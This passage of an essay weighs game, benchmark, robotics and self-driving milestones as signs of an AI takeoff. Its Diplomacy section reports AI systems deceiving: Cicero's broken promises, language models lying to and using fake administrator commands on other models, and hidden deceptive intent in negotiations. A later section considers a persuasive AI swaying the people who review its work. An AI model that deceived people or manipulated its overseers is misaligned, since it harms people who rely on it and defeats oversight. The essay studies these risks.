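| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and those for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by mid-November, eight months after the benchmark's launch, but users still complained of faults, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

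Some of the ability behind this jump existed before the official scores reflected it. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the games as short strings of text, and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level. The check was crude because some of the puzzles are spatial, but it suggests that the grids were a large part of the difficulty. By July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had reached 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, without retraining either model (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). Their harness had the models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. Although they used the stronger model to rerun games that went badly and kept the better score, anyone who relied on the official figure of 7.8% that month would have badly underestimated what the available models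 could do.

ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games, but GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize describes performance as close to all-or-nothing, because a model that has worked out a game's mechanics usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Scores can therefore stay near zero while models get steadily closer to working the games out, then climb within a few months.

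### Long video games

Long video games test whether a model can pursue one goal for hours or days. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* described how, in spring 2025, Claude had spent more than a month failing to finish Pokémon Red, a children's game from the 1990s. Claude succeeded only after more than a year of new models. *On getting unstuck* reports gradual gains in memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding fixation on one idea, with no clear turning point. The harness also changed during that time, and *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* warns that the game is too long and expensive to be a rigorous benchmark.

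Claude Fable 5 later finished the related game Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots. In *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze confirmed that the feat was real but doubted that vision explained it. During qingze's run, the model wrote down the item name "Oak's Parcel" 141 turns before the game first showed it. qingze's *The Brave Wanderer* attributes half of the model's fluency to memorised walkthroughs and argues that a fair test needs a map the model hasn't memorised. GPT-5.6 Sol has passed roughly this kind of test by beating a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended.

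The most demanding run so far was in Minecraft, where players start with nothing and must complete a long chain of tasks before they can fight a dragon. In 2022, researchers called beating the dragon from scratch a moonshot. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four copies of Google's model this goal but no strategy for reaching it. The agents divided the work among themselves, wrote 2,783 short programs to control their characters, and won after 27 hours and 605 deaths. The computing would have cost about $520 at list prices.

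The agents' performance was uneven. To find an underground fortress, one agent threw two magical objects that fly towards it, recorded their paths and calculated where they crossed. The result was 43 metres from the right room. But the team took about 21 hours to realise that crystals on nearby pillars kept healing the dragon, which beginners' guides explain. The agents also read the game's state as text, so they never had to interpret a picture.

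Most such runs involve similar allowances. When GPT-6 Astra completed the puzzle game Portal in about 24 hours, the game paused while the model worked out its next move, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* (Tom's Hardware). *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Lumine 2, a much smaller model, finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 from the screen alone, but only after its developers had trained it on more than 10,000 hours of play in 134 games.

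### What a win is evidence for

A specialised program's win shows that the game can be won without general intelligence and that a particular method works under the game's conditions. The second finding is more useful for anyone watching for a takeoff. AlphaZero's success was a reason to expect rapid progress wherever a computer can generate attempts and grade them exactly. Some AI research tasks fit that description, such as making code run faster, but choosing a research direction doesn't, because the grade comes late and depends on expensive experiments.

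A general model's win at an unfamiliar game is evidence of skills closer to those needed for research. To score well on ARC-AGI-3, a model has to form hypotheses, test them efficiently and drop the wrong ones, and the best models went from almost no success to better than the typical tester within a year. This should raise estimates of how much experimental work AI can take over. But the designers built a solution into every one of these games, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, while researchers have neither guarantee.

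ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it kept that view when GPT-6 Astra came within a tenth of a point of a perfect score. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027. It is also considering how to test for recursive self-improvement itself.

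## What did playing Diplomacy signal?

Diplomacy, a board game first sold in 1959, consists mostly of negotiation, which chess and Go don't involve. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), people long considered the game beyond AI's abilities because winning depends on social coordination as much as on tactics.

### Why Diplomacy looked like a better test

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in 1901 and compete for 34 supply centres on a map. Whoever holds a majority wins. All units are equally strong, so an attacker needs support from a second unit to dislodge a defender, and that unit may belong to another player. Before each turn, players talk privately in pairs, but no promise is binding. Everyone then submits orders at the same time. *Six Hours as a Weekend Dictator* (Chase Carter, 2026) describes alliances that form and dissolve from one turn to the next, but also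 mentions a professional scene in which elite players are said to win without lying.

Playing Diplomacy well seemed to require skills that also matter in politics and business, such as working out what other people want and persuading them, so a win looked like evidence of abilities that would carry over to the real world. A win also looked ominous, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On the Diplomacy AI* that anyone who had to pick a scary-sounding game for an AI would pick Diplomacy.

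AlphaZero's method of learning purely from self-play doesn't work when players need human allies. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report that a self-play program with superhuman results in a two-player version of the game did badly when it played with several people, because it ignored conventions that human allies expected it to follow.

### How Cicero planned and talked

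In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta solved this problem with Cicero, which combined a planning program with a small language model. They trained the language model on 40,408 online games containing almost 13 million messages.

Cicero first predicted the other players' moves. One model, trained to imitate people, estimated the probability of each move from the board and the conversation. Imitation alone was unreliable because the model learned accidental links between phrases and moves. The planner therefore modeled each player as trying to do well without straying far from normal human play. With the other players' moves held fixed, it gave each move a probability proportional to τ·exp(Q/λ), where τ is the imitation model's probability, Q is the move's expected value to the player, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows human play.

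Suppose that people in some position attack 20% of the time and otherwise hold back, and that attacking is worth 0.1 more. The predicted chance of an attack rises to about 40% with λ at 0.1, and to about 88% with λ at 0.03. The formula also gave Cicero some protection against liars. Cicero had no separate test for whether a message was honest, but the formula raised the predicted chance of betrayal when a player would gain by breaking a promise.

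Cicero then chose the move with the best expected result given those predictions, with a small bonus for moves that fitted its earlier messages. It based each message on two moves for the current turn, its own planned move and the recipient's move that would help Cicero most, chosen from those the recipient was reasonably likely to accept. The language model turned the pair into a sentence, such as a request for support in exchange for help elsewhere. Experts judged 93% of these messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76% for a language model that was given neither the plan nor the state of the board.

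Filters then removed nonsense and messages that contradicted the plan. Another filter estimated how each message would change the other players' moves and dropped messages that would hurt Cicero, such as one warning a neighbour of an attack. Cicero recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who did not know an AI was playing. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%. Seven equal players would average about 14%. Cicero ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, which left little time to question an odd message, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspected that this helped Cicero pass as human.

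### Tactics or persuasion?

The result did not show whether Cicero was winning through its tactics or its dialogue. Judging from a sample game, Zvi Mowshowitz thought its tactics were mediocre. One of Cicero's authors replied in the comments on his blog that expert players generally rated its tactics as extremely strong and saw more room for improvement in its dialogue.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tested this in 24 new games, each with two to four people playing against copies of Cicero. The copies won 20 games. Their advantage was smaller than that total suggests, because they filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good.

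Before each round of talks, players recorded the orders they planned to give. An attempt at persuasion succeeded if the recipient then made a suggested move that they had not planned. People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people:

| Persuader | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

The players in these games knew that some opponents were AI, and by the end they could usually tell which ones. They may have trusted advice less when they suspected it came from an AI, so Cicero could have been more persuasive in 2022, when nobody was looking for it.

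Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which only some could send messages. Copies that sent the most useful kind of message gained about 0.2 more supply centres than those that sent random old messages, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Copies playing France gained 2.8 more centres than those playing Russia. Copies of Cicero were hard to persuade, so we can't infer much from this about the value of talking to people. But together with the persuasion rates, it suggests that Cicero won mainly by choosing good moves.

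### Did Cicero deceive people?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Critics disagreed, and Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Deceived Players to Reach Diplomacy Top 10%*, repeats the charge that Cicero made promises it never intended to keep.

Some of Cicero's broken promises have an innocent explanation. In a published game, Cicero, playing Austria, told Russia that it would keep troops out of Galicia, then moved an army in. Cicero's messages matched its plan when it sent them, but nothing made it keep to that plan if a later conversation led it to choose a different one.

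Peter Park and colleagues (2024) described a case that is harder to excuse. Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded those waters. Once England was reassured, Cicero told Germany that they could go ahead. Cicero had agreed to the attack before it reassured England, so a later change of plan doesn't explain the false promise. Its design still may. The planner chose only the current turn's move, while a model that imitated people supplied the moves behind messages about later turns, so a promise about a later turn could sound sincere without any plan behind it.

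Wongkamjan and colleagues calculated that Cicero broke a specific commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other. Only about half of the cases their software flagged were real, and it could not recognise a betrayal of a loosely worded alliance. People still suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they did each other.

Whether this counts as deception depends on whether deception requires an intention to mislead. For someone looking for warning signs, it matters more that a system built to be honest from moment to moment still misled people who relied on it over several turns.

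Cicero also changed opinions about the game. In *Meta AI announces Cicero*, a 2022 discussion, one commenter thought the result showed little about AI capabilities and suggested that expert play might not need much backstabbing. People had similarly revised their view of chess after Deep Blue won.

### Language models without Diplomacy training

Cicero could play only Diplomacy. By 2025, general-purpose language models could play it from a written description of the board. Every, a technology publication, had a dozen of them play against each other, partly to see whether models designed as faithful assistants would keep their promises.

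*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a benchmark. The tested model always played France, and copies of one small model, Devstral-Small, played the other six powers. Each turn, the models negotiated for three rounds, then picked orders from a list of legal moves. Over 20 games, a model earned points for surviving, holding supply centres and winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 points and Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, had 40.6, which is too close to separate them. The weakest model scored 29.4.

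The models' scores had a correlation of 0.65 with their ratings on a general chatbot leaderboard. So for a general model, Diplomacy partly measures overall ability, which Cicero's result did not. But the instructions also mattered a lot. When Duffy and colleagues told Devstral-Small to play aggressively, it won nine games out of ten instead of three. No people took part, so the scores can't be compared with Cicero's.

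Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises of four models, which broke between 35% and 51% of them. Some of these broken promises were probably mistakes rather than deliberate betrayals. The models broke promises to support another player's unit about two thirds to three quarters of the time, and support orders were also the ones they most often got wrong. They kept most of their promises to stay neutral, which require no complicated orders. An AI judge decided which promises counted as broken, and repeated judgements agreed only moderately.

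In a separate experiment, a model played Turkey, which every other power regarded as an enemy, and had one round of talks to win one of them over. Lies worked 11% of the time, while appeals to reason, empathy or fairness had very little effect. A fake command from an administrator, telling the recipient to obey, worked 31% of the time. The recipients were all copies of another small model, Mistral-Small, and this trick would hardly work on a person.

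### Measuring persuasion directly

Playing Diplomacy was supposed to be a warning sign that AI could persuade and manipulate people. Most of the newer games test AI systems only against each other, so they show a readiness to deceive but not how well the deception would work on people. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) put three leading models in simulated nuclear crises, where, without being told to, they signalled intentions they did not mean to follow. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) had models play Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret team has to bluff to survive, and found that they could run a conspiracy but were limited at long-term strategy.

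*Cooperate to Compete* (2026) included human players in a conquest game with negotiation. People won 41.5% of the time, significantly more often than the study's standard AI players. The private reasoning of one newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed that it sent a deceptive message in 31% of its negotiations. People kept their agreements less often than the AI players did, but the researchers couldn't read people's private reasoning to count their lies.

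Even among people, success at Diplomacy depends on more than charm or deceit. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* that discussing concrete moves was the tactic most closely associated with gaining supply centres, followed by building rapport. Both correlations were weak (0.24 and 0.20), and players with better positions may simply have had more to discuss.

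Experiments outside games measure persuasion separately from tactics. In 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When the model had basic personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the comparisons that were not tied. Without those details, it did about as well as a person. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders try to talk quiz takers into particular answers. Claude succeeded more often, whether the answer was right or wrong.

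The largest of these studies, a 2025 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, covered 19 models, 707 political issues and almost 77,000 people. Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained specifically to persuade, and up to 27% more persuasive when given different instructions. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

These experiments measure persuasion better than a Diplomacy ranking does, because they use human subjects and good moves can't make up for weak arguments. But they mostly record what people say after a short conversation with little at stake. In Diplomacy, players have to act on what they were told while rivals warn them against it. Wongkamjan and colleagues' method, which compares people's plans before a conversation with what they do afterwards, captures more of what manipulation would involve. Using it with current models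 and longer negotiations would test the original worry more directly.

### What persuasion could change in a takeoff

Skill at persuasion is weak evidence that recursive self-improvement is near. Cicero outplayed most of its league but could not help build its successor. Hackenburg and colleagues' results also suggest that a developer can make a model much more persuasive by training it to persuade, so a sudden rise in persuasiveness need not reflect progress in general ability, let alone in research.

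Persuasion would matter more once a takeoff was under way. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists social manipulation and the ability to improve one's own intelligence as separate "superpowers", and argues that a system with the second could use it to acquire the first. It is much less plausible that a system could use social manipulation to acquire the ability to improve itself, since persuading people doesn't produce a better training method. A persuasive system could, however, get more computing power, or convince the people reviewing its work to approve changes they should have rejected. It could also weaken the public response to other warning signs, because one model can hold millions of conversations at once.

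OpenAI's first framework for tracking dangerous capabilities, published in December 2023, treated persuasion as one of four main categories. In April 2025, the company removed persuasion from the framework, choosing to handle that risk mainly through rules on how people may use its products, and made AI self-improvement its own tracked category.

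## What do self-driving cars and robot athletes tell us?

Board games and Diplomacy take place entirely in symbols, and a program that plays badly only loses. A car or a running robot has to see and move in the physical world, where a mistake can kill someone. The car industry was wrong by many years about when self-driving cars would arrive, even though it had working prototypes.

### From desert races to robotaxis

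In March 2004, DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle was fastest over a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles set out and none finished. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after about seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a similar course, and Stanford University's entry won in just under seven hours. In 2007, DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a disused air base, where the cars had to obey traffic rules among other moving vehicles. Six of the 11 finalists completed the course, which had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights.

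Google hired engineers from the leading teams and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo. In October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in one of the project's cars, which had no steering wheel or pedals.

Many executives thought the rest would follow quickly. In 2016, Ford promised robotaxis without steering wheels by 2021, and Lyft's president expected self-driving cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years. Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted that there would be more than a million Tesla robotaxis the following year. Waymo was overconfident too, announcing plans in March 2018 for up to 20,000 Jaguar cars, which it said could serve a million trips a day.

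Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By early 2023, its cars had driven their first million miles with nobody at the wheel, and Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for the police over that distance. Weekly paid rides reached 100,000 in August 2024, according to Reuters' *Alphabet's Waymo robotaxi unit doubles its paid rides in three months*. The forecasting site FutureSearch puts them at 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026.

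In November 2026, Waymo still said it was providing more than half a million trips a week. It had 4,488 cars and served 15 US cities, as Hong reported in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026). Half a million trips a week is about 71,000 a day, or a fourteenth of the number Waymo suggested in 2018. Waymo (2025) expected to reach a million rides a week by the end of 2026. FutureSearch thinks that is very unlikely, although it estimates that the true figure has risen to between 550,000 and 700,000. The Chinese company Baidu, another large operator, reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025.

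### How safe the cars are

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes the crash rates for those miles beside an estimate for human drivers on the same kinds of street:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

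The human rate for injury crashes includes an upward correction because people don't report about 32% of them to the police. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage about 74%, which is still large. The comparison leaves out freeways.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The second figure varied widely by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. No other company volunteers this figure, so outsiders can't calculate how often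 those companies' cars crash.

### What 99% success per mile means

Suppose a car can drive 99% of miles without needing a person to step in. Waymo's average ride in California is 4.25 miles, and this car would complete about 96% of such rides without help. It would have a 65% chance of completing ten in a row, so a company could easily use it for an impressive demonstration.

Over a million miles, the same car would fail 10,000 times. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes over that distance. If only one failure in a hundred hurt somebody, the car would still cause 100 injury crashes, about 27 times the human rate. If every failure hurt somebody, the car would have to become about 2,650 times as reliable to match human drivers, succeeding on 99.9996% of miles. A team that halved the car's failures every year would need more than 11 years to reach that level.

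The car that carried Mahan, who is blind, through a city without incident was already more than 99% reliable. But in the 14 months to November 2015, Google's test drivers took control 341 times in about 424,000 miles, or about once every 1,250 miles. Google judged that the car would otherwise have hit something in 13 of those cases, which would have been about 31 collisions per million miles.

Reliability of this kind is also slow to prove. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they killed people no more often than human drivers did. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Waymo did not reach roughly that total until 2026.

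Waymo's cars still get stuck fairly often. In California, Waymo's remote staff helped a car 4.9 times per 1,000 miles between July and September, or about once every 200 miles, according to Hubbard's analysis of regulators' data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). The imaginary 99% car fails only twice as often, but a Waymo car can usually detect when it needs help and wait safely for it. Much of the progress since 2015 has therefore come from making failures harmless, as well as rarer.

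### Rare situations, regulation and cost

Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year meets a one-in-a-million-miles situation about once every 77 years. By late November 2026, Waymo's fleet was driving about 6 million miles a week, so it met each such situation about six times a week. There are also many kinds of rare situation, and engineers can't list them all in advance.

Waymo's trouble with freeway roadworks shows how hard it is to fix even a known problem. The company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, then stopped them in May 2026 after cars had driven past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes. Waymo recalled 3,871 cars for a software change and resumed freeway rides in July. On 5 November, three cars drove into a closed section of US 101 near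 San Francisco. A day later, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic.

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company paused freeway rides everywhere else too (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo said the incidents on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It then issued two more recalls, which concerned closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The second problem included cars that stopped for a police officer's hand signal but did not stay stopped (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's cars because the cars share their software, whereas a human driver who misreads a gesture doesn't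 pass the mistake on to other drivers.

Regulators can stop a whole service over a few incidents. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Waymo's rival Cruise hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis the next year. But regulation explains only part of the long delay. Arizona imposed few restrictions on driverless cars from early on, but Waymo's service there stayed small for years.

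Running a self-driving car service is also expensive. Waymo's owner, Alphabet, reports Waymo's results together with those of several smaller businesses, and Hong notes that this group lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo pays for cars, sensors, depots and remote staff, and its cars drove 47.9% of their California miles that quarter without a rider. Demonstrations avoid most of these costs because they need only a few cars, and engineers can choose the route.

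This delay is a poor guide to how long it would take to automate AI research. A researcher who tries a hundred ideas and finds one that works may have had an excellent year. An AI company can likewise use a system that fails most of the time, as long as it can easily recognise the failures. The company doesn't need a regulator's permission to start, and software that works can spread through it in a day. AI research is more like driving where mistakes are expensive or hard to notice, as when a fault spoils a months-long training run. There, people may have to supervise AI long after it first looks capable.

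### Robots at sport

The founders of RoboCup, an international robotics competition that began in 1997, want a team of autonomous humanoid robots to beat the reigning football World Cup champions under official rules by 2050. In June 2025, humanoids played three-a-side matches in Beijing without human control, and Tsinghua University's team won the final 5–3. The robots often fell, and staff carried two off on stretchers. In July, Tsinghua won RoboCup's league for adult-sized humanoids, which uses a pitch about 14 metres long. A professional match has 22 players, who can collide at full speed, on a pitch about 105 metres long.

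Drones have come much closer to human champions. Swift, which Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Intel presented in 2023, won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots and flew the fastest lap. It estimated its position from an onboard camera and motion sensors, and a small neural network turned that estimate into commands for the motors. Swift took less than an hour to learn to race in a simulator. Because a simulator never matches reality exactly, the researchers recorded real flights, measured where the simulation had been wrong, and trained the network further with those errors included.

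The course was indoors, and Swift had the positions of its seven gates in advance. Of the ten races Swift lost, it hit a gate or its opponent in eight and was slower in the other two. It couldn't recover from a crash as human pilots sometimes could, and a change in lighting might have caused it to make errors. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former league champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi. It used a single forward-facing camera, but it too flew a marked course.

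Table tennis adds an opponent who tries to make the task difficult. In 2024, a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 matches against people of different skill levels. It beat all the beginners and 55% of the intermediate players, but lost to every advanced player. The robot could not serve, so the human served every point.

Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, plays under official rules with licensed umpires. In trials published in *Nature* in April 2026, it won three of five matches against elite amateurs and lost both matches against professionals. Sony says Ace has since beaten professionals. Ace tracks the ball with cameras all around the court, and some of them follow the logo printed on the ball to measure its spin, while a person has to judge spin from one position. Ace also plays from a fixed installation, so it never has to keep its balance.

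The fastest improvement came in running. At the first Beijing half-marathon for humanoid robots, in April 2025, 21 robots started and six finished. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours 40 minutes and 42 seconds. It followed a human runner, fell once and needed three battery changes. A year later, a robot from the phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the human world record of about 57 minutes.

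Honor's winner navigated by itself, but barriers separated its course from the human runners. People steered more than half of the robots by remote control. One of these finished in 48 minutes 19 seconds but lost because the rules added a 20% penalty for remote control. Running 21 kilometres fast also depends partly on motors, batteries and cooling. The result shows great progress in building robot legs, but much less in robots' ability to make decisions.

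In all these sports, the robots do best where engineers can simulate the physics accurately and limit what can happen. A ball in flight follows known laws, and a drone can crash a million times in a simulator without damaging any hardware. Football is harder to simulate because it depends on contact between many bodies.

### Moravec's paradox

A champion racing drone can't clear a table. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could more easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving, an observation known as Moravec's paradox.

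Moravec's explanation was that animals have been under evolutionary pressure to see, balance and grasp for hundreds of millions of years, so the human brain does these things very well and without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is much more recent. People find algebra hard because they are bad at it, and they underestimate how much skill it takes to pick up a cup. Anyone who predicts what AI will master first by how hard tasks feel will therefore often get the order wrong.

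Modern AI has added another reason. Language models learn from trillions of words that people already wrote for other purposes, but nobody recorded the forces in people's fingers while they cooked or folded shirts. Robotics companies have to collect such data themselves or produce it in simulators. Mistakes are also harder to undo for a robot that drops a glass than for a model that can test a program, find an error and try again within seconds.

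The paradox is a tendency with large exceptions. Factory robots have long been better than people at precise, repeated movements. Computers in 1988 were bad at plenty of intellectual work, such as writing an essay or following a conversation.

By 2026, the gap was narrowing. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of household challenges for humanoid robots, such as hanging up a dress shirt and unlocking a door with a key. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Holson had thought home robots were 15 years away, and that robots beat the test within months.

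General-purpose language models had also begun to control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated humanoid. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and lighting. The models, which included GPT-6.2 Astra, were not built to control robots and had very little practice. But a simulated robot never wears out or injures anyone, so success in simulation is weaker evidence than success in a real kitchen or factory.

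These models are much better at deciding what a robot should do than at moving it. In tests by Anthropic, they mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but completed real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used the same division of work on a real humanoid. GPT Astra tidied a kitchen it had never seen by choosing from ready-made skills, such as walking to a place or opening a drawer.

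RoboColiseum, a simulated competition, showed a similar pattern. Four leading models beat specialised robot software at following instructions and spatial understanding, but all four lost to it at tasks such as opening doors and pouring, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report. In one task, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. The model succeeded when the instructions mentioned the handles.

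Slow tasks that allow several attempts suit language models better. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge and got a very good result after five tries. Programming a robot suits language models better still. Anthropic asked teams of people to connect to a robot dog and get it to carry out a series of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 later did every task that any team had completed, and did each at least ten times as fast. A researcher did little more than plug in the laptop and approve commands.

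### Physical skill and the two routes to a takeoff

A hard takeoff through software would need very little physical skill, so it could happen before robots can drive through roadworks or return a serve. It would run on chips that companies already have, and technicians could keep replacing broken parts in data centres. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed self-driving cars as an early warning sign of general AI, but AI could take over all AI research while cars still needed remote help.

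A takeoff through hardware is different, because AI could expand its own computing power without depending on people only if machines could mine and refine materials, build factories and power stations, and install and repair the equipment inside. Chip factories already move silicon wafers around automatically, but people still do most of the construction and maintenance. Each of the newest lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which print the patterns on advanced chips, arrives in about 250 crates and takes some 250 engineers around six months to assemble. That work requires far more judgement and dexterity than running a half-marathon on a closed course.

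Clumsy robots are therefore weak evidence against a software takeoff being close and stronger evidence against a hardware takeoff being close. Suppose someone gives each a 20% chance of being close. They might think robots would still be clumsy with 70% probability if a software takeoff were close and 80% if it weren't. Seeing clumsy robots should then lower their estimate only to about 18%. For hardware, they might put those probabilities at 10% and 80%, because machines that were about to build their own factories should already be skilled. Their estimate should then fall to about 3%. These numbers are invented, but the difference doesn't depend on their exact values.

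The argument about hardware is somewhat weaker because people can do the physical work that robots can't. AI could design the factories, plan the work and pay people to carry it out, so chip production could grow faster even without capable robots. The expansion would still depend on how quickly companies could hire and train builders and technicians, so a rise within months is unlikely.

Robots may also stop being clumsy soon after a software takeoff begins. Controlling a robot is largely a software problem, and Swift's hour in a simulator suggests how fast a machine can learn once the simulator is good enough. Better AI could write better simulators and learn more from each real trial. It would still have to wait for factories to make the robots and for those robots to encounter rare situations in the real world, as Waymo's cars have been doing for years. If robots already in use suddenly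 became much better at many unrelated tasks, with no change to their motors or sensors, the cause would have to be better software, and it would be worth checking whether AI wrote it.

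## How well did forecasters predict when milestones would fall?

Preparing for a hard takeoff depends on predicting dates well, because a government that expects a milestone in 2035 may have nothing ready if it arrives in 2027. Forecasts can be wrong by years, as the car industry's were for robotaxis. Since 2016, AI researchers and experienced forecasters have recorded many predictions, and enough of the dates have passed to check some of them.

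### What AI researchers expected

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 answered. In the survey, run in mid-2016, the team asked when 32 milestones would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could reach them within a year if it chose to. Each person judged a few milestones, so between 24 and 52 people judged each one. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Their forecast was the year when the averaged probability reached 50%.

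The team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 researchers answered the 2023 round, 15% of those the team reached, and that each of 39 tasks drew about 250 estimates. Grace ran a fourth round in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed its results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

The wording of the questions changed the answers. Half of the respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached. The others gave the probability that it would be reached by set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Both versions collect the same information, but in 2023 the forecast for AI that beats people at every task was 17 years away when respondents named years and 34 years away when they gave probabilities. Asking about jobs instead of tasks made a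 bigger difference. The combined forecast was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that can do every job.

The 2016 answers were also hard to reconcile. Respondents expected AI to beat people at every task in 45 years. But they expected it to take 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied, to do the job of an AI researcher, which is made up of such tasks.

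Respondents' views on the question closest to a hard takeoff have hardly changed. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave about even odds to the argument that AI doing nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. But the median chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level AI was only 20%, and the median chance that AI would be vastly better than people at everything by then was 10%.

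Forecasts for individual milestones have moved both earlier and later since 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey by a related team, found that researchers expected 13 of 18 milestones to arrive earlier than forecast in 2016. In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that forecasts for 15 of 18 milestones were later than those made in 2016.

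### Which milestones have fallen?

The table compares some of the forecasts with what has happened since.

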